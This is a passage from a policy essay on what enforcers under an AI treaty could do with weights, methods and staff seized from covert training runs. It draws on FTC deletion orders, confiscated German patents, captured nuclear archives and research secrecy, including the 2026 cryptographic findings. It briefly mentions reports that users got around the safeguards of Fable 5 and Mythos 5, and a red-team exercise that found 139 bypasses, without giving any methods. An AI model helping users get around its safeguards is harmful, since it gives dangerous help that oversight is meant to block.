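Sharing seized research would also give rivals a reason to make accusations. Suppose a company's research is worth $2 billion to a foreign government, and an accusation has a 10% chance of leading to a seizure that gives the government access to it. The accusation is then worth $200 million on average, so even a false one is worthwhile unless it costs the accuser more than that. Destroying the model would usually weaken this motive but not remove it, because a rival still gains when a competitor loses its best model. A treaty could bar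 any government that accuses, inspects or votes from receiving the seized research. In MIRI's design, that would exclude the United States and China in most cases.

The right choice depends partly on which rule the developer broke. A company that fails to notify the European Commission may have been entitled to train the model it hid, in which case deleting the model would be a harsh penalty for missing paperwork. Under a ban on large training runs, the model itself is forbidden, and it seems best to seal the weights immediately, allow a short period of testing, and destroy them after any appeal.

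### What the draft treaties provide

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Officials must watch the destruction, and nobody may salvage the parts without permission.

The draft has no rule for the weights from an illegal run. The nearest provision requires a member that discovers a run above the limits to halt and report it, and lets the run resume only if the technical body approves. This seems to imply that the weights survive, and it could let a developer finish a forbidden run with permission.

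Declared runs have better safeguards. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the training site. The technical body can ask for copies of a model and test them, but other members get access only if the owner agrees. Extending these rules to seized models would mean studying them under guard.

The rule that the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China works against this. The draft does not specify whether "everything" includes copies of models. If it does, each seizure would deliver the weights to the two governments best able to use them.

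Seized methods raise a similar problem. Members are not allowed to share prohibited research, but their national agencies must pass reports of accidental discoveries to the technical body's research division, where every member has a representative. A result too dangerous to publish could therefore reach an official from every member state. The earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It* keeps information about declared runs inside the agency unless it finds a violation, so secrets could start to spread once it finds one.

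Trager's certification scheme leaves penalties to each country, which would have to make its own rules for seized models. The European Commission can already take a model off the market, but the developer keeps the weights.

### Orders to delete a model

The closest legal precedent comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Since 2019, it has made several companies delete models built on data they had improperly obtained or used, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or any algorithm developed with it.

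The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data and since gone bankrupt. The second concerned Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. The Everalbum settlement dates from 11 January 2021 (Higgins, 2021, *FTC Orders AI Company to Delete its Model*) and the final order from May (Hutson and Winters, 2022, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*). Commissioners had previously let violators keep technology that drew much of its value from improperly obtained data, according to a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

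| Company | Date | What it had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Algorithms derived from consumers' data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Facial recognition technology improved with users' photos |
| Kurbo and WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | March 2022 | Any models or algorithms built with children's data |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | AI tools built with customers' biometric data |
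| X-Mode Social | 2024 | "Data products", including models and algorithms |

Kurbo and its parent company also paid $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) pointed out that deletion might become a standard penalty even where the use of models was not the main issue. A company can easily accept such a term if it has no valuable model to lose. The Rite Aid case was more substantial because the pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in its shops. The FTC relied there on its power over unfair practices, which Locke Lord (2024) describes as harder to use than its power over deception. The FTC later sought similar remedies against X-Mode, a location-data broker, and Avast, an antivirus company.

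These orders show that a regulator can deny a company the benefit of a model without keeping a copy. The companies did the deleting themselves, so the FTC had no technology to gain from bringing a case. This works when a company has assets and executives within reach of American courts, which can punish it for lying about the deletion. A state hiding a training run would not fear that punishment. The orders also left companies free to build a replacement with lawful data, which a ban on large training runs would have to prevent.

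Deletion has critics even in consumer protection. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, argues that deletion can undermine the principles it is meant to promote, and that regulators should consider whether it addresses the harm and how it affects everyone along the supply chain. For example, if a covert model came to light a year after release, deleting it would harm hospitals or software firms that had built products on it in good faith.

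The FTC may also be losing interest in these deletions. Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see them as "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He did not rule out deletion.

### What happened after the United States shared German patents

The best evidence on sharing confiscated research comes from the First World War. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress changed the Trading with the Enemy Act so that the government could confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed many of them to American companies, mostly between 1919 and 1922. The licences were cheap, and several companies could license the same patent.

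Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured how licensing confiscated patents to American firms affected American invention. They sorted 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent in 336 of those fields. They compared how patenting by Americans changed in these fields and in the rest, which had experienced the same tariffs and improvements in scientific education.

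Moser and Voena found that each licensed field gained an extra 0.151 American patents a year, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.619, though their headline estimate is 20%. They found no effect among French inventors, who could not use the licences. American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow. Moser and Voena tested for this using all the patents that firms could have licensed, and concluded that the choice of fields had, if anything, made the effect look smaller.

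The full benefits took eight or nine years to appear after licensing began, partly because American chemists had to learn how to make the products. At a trial in 1923, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make the gout drug cincophen from the confiscated German patents. BASF had omitted crucial details from its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and American firms needed almost a decade to replicate the process.

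*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that German firms whose patents the Americans had licensed produced 30% more inventions afterwards, even though foreigners could take their research. An earlier version, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), describes the data, which cover 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. Of the 4,814 firms in the sample, 50, including Bayer and BASF, had lost control of at least one licensed US patent.

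That version compared research fields and found an increase of 28%, or 17% for the more valuable patents, which suggests that some of the extra patents were defensive and not worth much. Its estimate for individual firms was 91%, three times the published figure, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Patenting in the licensed fields may also have begun to rise slightly faster before 1918. The evidence that licensing increased patenting is still fairly convincing, and the increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition. The most likely explanation is that new American rivals forced the German firms to keep inventing.

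Sharing the confiscated inventions seems to have sped up research in both countries, which is encouraging for governments that want useful research to spread but a warning for those trying to stop a technology. The comparison has limits. Anyone could already read a German patent, so confiscation removed only a legal barrier, whereas seizing a covert model would reveal something secret. The German firms also kept their laboratories, staff and domestic patents.

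### Captured documents without their authors

After the Second World War, the Allies took much more than patents from Germany. According to *Taking Nazi Technology* (O'Reagan, 2019), the Americans screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and research institutes and selected tens of millions for reports that companies could buy. Walker (1946) describes in *Harper's Magazine* how the German Patent Office had hidden secret patents down a 1,600-foot mine shaft under cylinders of liquid oxygen. The papers were too fragile to bring up, so the Americans lowered a crew to microfilm them underground.

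Much of this effort was wasted. Cassidy (2019), in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's book, notes that many microfilm reels went unread because nobody had indexed them. The Soviet Union shipped whole buildings home and could not reassemble some of them because it lacked blueprints. American engineers gained valuable technology in aerospace and chemicals, but they also brought over German technicians to help.

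O'Reagan concludes that reports were seldom enough without the skills and experience of the people who wrote them, and quotes a 1948 interview in which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer said that information travels best if you "wrap it up in a person". The French sent students to train in German institutes and invited German experts to visit French companies. According to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, this was fruitful, while the American and British reports were relatively ineffective.

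O'Reagan suggests that governments should worry less about leaked USB drives and more about building scientific relationships across borders. Model weights are an important exception because they are close to a finished product. German blueprints alone would not be enough to make jet engines, but a competent engineer with enough chips can run a model from its weights without meeting the people who trained it.

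The lesson applies better to training methods. Large runs fail in ways that no document fully explains, so an enforcer with only the code might need months to repeat a result. It would probably need less time than the American chemists did, because AI can now read and index millions of pages very quickly. For the same reason, governments could now use captured files that, like the microfilm, would once have gone unread.

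### Whether seized evidence is reliable

Seized material is also evidence, and the accused will often call it fake. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a tonne of records on Iran's past nuclear weapons work, including some 55,000 pages and 55,000 files on discs. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television that April, and Iranian officials dismissed them as fabrications. Outsiders had reason to be careful about trusting the records, because Israel wanted the United States to leave the 2015 nuclear deal, which it did eight days after the broadcast.

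Israel gave the material to the IAEA, which could check parts of it through inspections. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two places where it suspected past undeclared work. Iran refused for months, objecting to questions based on material from a hostile intelligence service, but let inspectors in that August and September. Their samples from both sites contained processed uranium, which was among the unexplained traces behind the non-compliance finding of June 2025. The samples gave governments that distrusted Israel a reason to take the archive seriously, though they did not prove that every page was authentic.

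Inspectors from an AI oversight body could similarly take digital fingerprints of the files in front of both sides before removing anything. They could then repeat parts of the training, as with a declared run, to check that the seized data and code produced the seized weights. Israel also withheld some weapons-design material from the journalists it invited to see the archive. An AI body would likewise have to show enough evidence to be believed without publishing the training method.

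Authentic records can still be worthless. In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors at the Dachau concentration camp immersed prisoners in freezing water, supposedly to learn how to save airmen who came down at sea. They killed at least 80 people. American investigators searched for the records after the war, and researchers cited the results for decades. Ethicists debated whether anyone should use knowledge gained through murder, even if it could save lives.

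In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and concluded that the results could neither advance science nor save lives. The doctors had followed no orderly plan, and their report contradicted itself and left out basic facts such as the victims' ages and how well nourished they were. Berger also found signs that the lead experimenter, Sigmund Rascher, had falsified data.

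A covert training run is not comparable to those crimes, but Berger's work shows why investigators should check seized research before arguing about whether to use it. A secret project has no outside reviewers, and its staff may tell their superiors what they want to hear. If its files claim that a model passed every safety test, inspectors should repeat the tests, which they can do as long as nobody has destroyed the weights.

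### The people who trained the model

The staff of a covert project could rebuild much of it elsewhere, so an enforcer has to decide whether to prosecute them, hire them or pay them to do something else. Near the end of the Second World War, the Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. The United States also recruited German rocket engineers through Project Overcast, later called Paperclip, and overlooked the Nazi past of some of them. Recruiting them kept their skills from a rival but also helped the United States build its own missiles. A government that hired a covert AI team for its own laboratories would likewise gain the forbidden capability, even if it had deleted the seized weights.

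The International Science and Technology Center is a better precedent. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set it up after the Soviet collapse, when many weapons scientists were earning almost nothing. From 1994 it paid tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists to do civilian research in their own countries. It also put them in touch with foreign colleagues, who could notice if a scientist disappeared.

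Some evidence suggests that this kind of help worked. For a 2005 article in *International Security*, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were significantly less willing to go. The survey measured only stated willingness, and the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway.

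Money can also go to the wrong people. In 2007, auditors for the US Congress examined 97 projects in a similar programme run by the Department of Energy. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. The right people would be easier to identify in an AI programme, since Scher and colleagues estimate that those essential to frontier work number in the hundreds.

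Those people would be far more expensive, however. Paying 500 of them $1 million a year each would cost $500 million, around five times the annual budget of the OPCW. Some could earn much more from a developer outside the agreement. Soviet scientists needed a salary, whereas many AI researchers are already wealthy and may care more about finishing the work. Interesting research on permitted systems might attract them more than money.

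Paying people who broke the law could also encourage others to break it. The Soviet scientists had worked legally for their own government, so helping them did not reward a crime. An enforcer could prosecute the leaders of a covert project and offer the junior staff paid work if they explained what they had done and handed over any copies. Their help would make the seized files easier to interpret, and they might know where the remaining copies were.

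A programme like this also needs the cooperation of the state where the scientists live. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Center, which later moved its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan. A government that had ordered a covert run would probably refuse to let foreigners pay its engineers, and other states could then offer jobs only to those who managed to leave. The United States tried a small version of this in 1992, when Congress set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

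## What secrecy does to later research and to trust

A government that deletes or seals a covertly trained model also has to decide who may know how its developers made it. Secrecy could slow imitators, but it could also hold back harmless research and make officials' claims harder to check.

### Classifying research the government did not produce

American officials normally cannot classify a private company's discovery. A 2009 executive order lets them classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. A company that funds its own research and discovers a dangerous training method can therefore publish it unless another law forbids it.

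The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception. Under the Act, first passed in 1946, all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or on producing the nuclear material for them, is secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call such knowledge "born secret" because nobody has to classify it first. Even a bomb design that a student worked out at home would be secret. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the Act to classify parts of a method that a private Australian company had developed for enriching uranium with lasers.

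It is unclear how far the Act can override free speech. In March 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The Act would cover a bomb design that an AI model produced, but not a better way of training models, however dangerous, unless the method also revealed something about nuclear weapons.

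The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only if somebody applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency thinks publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and about 6,000 have been in force at any one time in recent years. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey an order, and breaking one is punishable by up to two years in prison. AI developers can avoid the Act by keeping their training methods as trade secrets, as they mostly do already, and nobody hiding a training run would describe it in a patent application.

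Congress has not extended either law to AI, so recent administrations have improvised. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers.

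The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has taken a less formal approach. This month *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any follow-up to small teams in close contact with it, as Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) recounts. Such a request needs no statute and gives the companies no order to challenge in court.

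### What secrecy and isolation did to later research

The economist Daniel Gross measured the effect of patent secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared the affected inventions and fields with others from the same period and tracked what inventors and companies did next.

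The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the secret ones, and made the secret inventions harder to commercialise. Companies moved their patenting out of the affected fields until at least 1960, fifteen years after the war. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because officials had chosen inventions with military value, and demand for some of those would have changed in peacetime anyway.

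Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied a much broader interruption in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. For years afterwards, the Allies kept scientists from Germany and its wartime partners out of international conferences and associations. The study compared how output changed after 1914 for scientists who had relied mainly on leading research from abroad and for those who had relied mainly on leading research from their own side.

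Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Output fell twice as much among scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of research as among those who had depended on the top 3%.

The war and the 1918 boycott blocked access to almost everything, whereas an AI oversight body might classify only a few training methods. But those methods would probably be among the field's most important results, and the boycott suggests that losing access to the best work does the most damage. Gross's findings suggest that researchers may also avoid neighbouring subjects.

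Whether slowing later research counts as damage depends on the purpose of the secrecy. MIRI's draft treaty would ban publishing certain research so that fewer people build on it. The damage is to research that everyone wants, such as medical AI or ways of detecting when a model is deceptive, if it depends on the same methods.

### How long a secret lasts

The best evidence that nuclear secrecy slowed a weapons programme comes from 1940. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, physicists at Columbia University, found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. At Szilard's urging, they did not publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result. The German project chose heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Publishing the Columbia result might have corrected the mistake, although some German physicists already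 suspected impurities, and army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much.

Spying gives another rough measure of how much time secrecy can gain. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If so, keeping the design secret would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about that long.

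When researchers stop publishing on a subject, their silence can also reveal that the work has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and told Stalin in a letter.

Other scientists may also make the discovery themselves. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They had a credible design within three years, but they did not have to obtain plutonium, which most countries would have found harder than designing the bomb. R. Scott Kemp argued in *International Security* in 2014 that many countries had built basic uranium centrifuges with little foreign help. Nuclear secrecy seems to have worked best as a supplement to controls on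 materials, and secrecy about AI training methods would probably work best alongside controls on chips.

| Secret | Who had it first | Who found it later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, a widely used encryption method | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, 1973 | Three academics at MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Two Israeli academics, about 1990 | 16 years |
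| Two-stage design of the hydrogen bomb | United States, 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | 3 years |

These are famous cases, so they do not show how long a typical secret lasts. That depends heavily on how many capable people are looking for the same result. If three outside teams each have a 20% chance of finding it in any given year, the chance that it is still secret after two years is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. AI increases the number of capable searchers, so a secret would probably not last as long now as the ones in these cases did.

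A short delay can still be valuable if somebody uses it, but secrecy without a plan for using the time mostly postpones the problem. Software companies can fix a flaw within weeks, and a government could use a year to improve its defences.

### The unexplained numbers in the elliptic-curve standard

Much of the web relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, in which computers use a public curve, defined by a few large numbers, to sign messages and agree on secret keys. If the curve has a hidden flaw, anyone who knows about it may be able to read or forge messages.

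The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published recommended curves in 2000. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, explains that each curve came from an arbitrary number called a seed, which the NSA had apparently supplied. Designers put the seed through SHA-1, a function that scrambles any input into a fixed-length output, and used the result to set some of the curve's numbers. This was supposed to reassure users, because nobody could start with a flawed curve and work backwards to a seed.

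A dishonest designer could get around this by trying many seeds. If the NSA knew of a secret flaw that affected one curve in a million, it would need to try about a million seeds to find one that produced a flawed curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) calculates how much effort such sabotage would take, without alleging that anyone had committed it. It also finds that stricter rules might not be enough. Brainpool, a European set of curves, took its seeds from the digits of π and e, but a designer free to choose among similar-looking procedures could still have exploited a one-in-a-million flaw.

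People had good reason to suspect the NSA because it had promoted another standard with unexplained numbers, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a key for predicting the generator's output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

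Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician thought to have produced the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves, died in early 2023. Schneier, in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reported a rumour that Solinas had made the seeds by scrambling English sentences, and publicised a $12,000 prize for finding them. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that finding an intelligible sentence would end serious doubts about where the seeds came from.

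Anthropic announced the answer on 16 October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. An internal version of its AI model, Claude, had worked it out in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a hidden sentence. Valsorda reproduced the result.

This makes a backdoor much less likely but does not rule it out, since somebody could have tried many starting times. If the clock counted whole seconds, a year of starting times would give about 31.5 million seeds, out of roughly 10⁴⁸ possible ones. A saboteur would have needed a flaw common enough to appear among roughly 30 million curves, yet obscure enough for outside researchers to miss for 26 years.

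The NSA had therefore supplied one set of unexplained numbers that was almost certainly rigged and another that almost certainly was not, and for years outsiders could not tell which was which. Secrecy had caused similar suspicion in the 1970s over DES, an American encryption standard. Its unexplained tables of numbers protected it against differential cryptanalysis, but IBM and the NSA were keeping that technique secret, and critics suspected a backdoor. The NSA could have avoided a quarter of a century of suspicion about the curves by publishing a short note and Solinas's program in 2000.

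### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026. The order was based on a report that users could get around the models' safeguards, and it left outsiders with much less to examine.

Anyone who has the model and knows the method can easily test a claim like this by repeating the method and seeing whether the model gives dangerous help. Checking whether other available models would give the same help takes a bit longer, but it matters more for deciding whether a ban is justified. Outside researchers could not run either test once Anthropic had switched the models off.

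The government's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, might have published an assessment. But that same month, officials told it to stop publishing its findings on models while they put the 2 June order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The unit continued testing internally.

The courts offered little help either. The main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional, but it would probably have lost sales while the case went on. The Greek outlet Reporter recounts that the company negotiated instead and that the talks ended with access restored. Negotiators, unlike a court, do not have to rule on whether the evidence was sound.

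Even the government's policy is hard to establish. A White House official told CNBC in the summer that cooperation was voluntary and that companies decided on their own releases. But VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly, but doesn't know why officials keep the heavier regulation hidden. If officials delayed a company's model, the company would have no way to find out whether its competitors were getting the same treatment.

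Officials can also withhold research for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped to run. NIST never published the resulting report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If officials do not have to give a reason for withholding research, outsiders cannot tell whether the results were dangerous or just embarrassing.

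### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They said the public was not in immediate danger and that NIST's newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

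They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check their statement that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government.

Some outside confirmation came from Britain. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, had said two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name them, and he said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His statement adds some support because a second government has staked its credibility on the claim. But the British agency works closely with the NSA, and it is unclear whether its mathematicians checked every step.

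Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had also been briefed. Asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography," according to Gongora in *Digital security*. His answer covers most of the older public-key encryption on the internet, so people can use it to decide what to replace, but they learn little from it about the discovery.

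Earlier results from Anthropic were much easier to check. In July it published an attack that works only on a smaller version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anyone could run the code, which recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is very easy to verify this way. A result that only speeds up an existing attack is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

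Anthropic's November papers on post-quantum cryptography based on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) show what reviewers can add. Anthropic gave its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). Some of them belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent experts that published its own assessment the same day as the papers. The panel could reassure people about the new attack because it had read the mathematics. It found that at the key sizes people use, the attack would take far more computing power than existing ones, which are themselves impractical, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports.

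Anthropic and OpenAI could have offered some evidence in December without revealing their methods. If their attacks were practical, the companies could have broken a test key supplied by an outsider. But according to VandeHei, they have not broken encryption and only think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They could still publish a digital fingerprint of their results now and use it later to prove what they knew and when.

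Even a fingerprint can reveal a secret text if the text is short enough to guess. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the lattice research, posted a fingerprint of one paper's title. Someone had worked out the title by the next morning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Adding a long random string to the title before taking the fingerprint would have prevented this.

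The case for withholding the methods for now is strong. Banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace the affected algorithms, and criminals or hostile states could use a published method in the meantime. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

However, two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may well do the same. The joint statement cites Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That weakens the case for the pause the NSA reportedly requested. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and a pause would leave less to steal.

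The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to leave a weakness unfixed. In this case, though, it is publicly urging users to abandon the weak algorithms, which is decent evidence of good faith. People who still distrust the agency can combine two encryption schemes based on different mathematics, as the review group recommends, so that an attacker has to break both.

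### How to restrict a result and keep trust

If an AI oversight body classified part of a seized project, it would need reviewers who did not work for the government that seized it. Some should come from countries that distrust that government, because their agreement would be the most convincing. The reviewers could publish their verdict on whether the danger was real without describing the training method.

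Each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. If 21 reviewers each have a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. With five reviewers, it is about 5%. A small panel would be better for something as dangerous as a cheap way to train a forbidden model, while a larger one would be reasonable for a flaw that companies could soon fix.

The body should also state what kind of harm it fears and which results it is withholding. In June, for example, officials could have said whether Fable 5 gave users help they could not get from other models. They could also have let cleared reviewers test that claim without publishing the bypass.

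Restrictions should expire unless someone justifies renewing them. Orders under the Invention Secrecy Act last one year, but the limit is weak because the agency that asked for an order also decides whether to renew it. An oversight body could give that decision to the reviewers. Software researchers customarily set stricter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

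Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Britain wants its highest-priority services to switch by 2031 and everyone else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. If Anthropic and OpenAI waited for everyone to switch, they would keep their methods secret for about nine years. They could instead set a review date for when the highest-priority services had switched, and publish sooner if somebody else found the weaknesses.

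A planned release also has to avoid causing panic. While Anthropic's lattice papers were with reviewers, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks and cryptocurrencies. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency users, then asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished commentators had waited for the disclosure. Waiting would have been easier if Anthropic had announced a date and said early that deployed systems were safe.

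Some training methods may never be safe to publish, particularly if they let a small group build a dangerous model on a few dozen chips. An oversight body could still release the test results and its reasons for restricting a method. It could also have a new panel re-examine each restriction every few years, since better defences might make the method harmless or independent researchers might publish it first.
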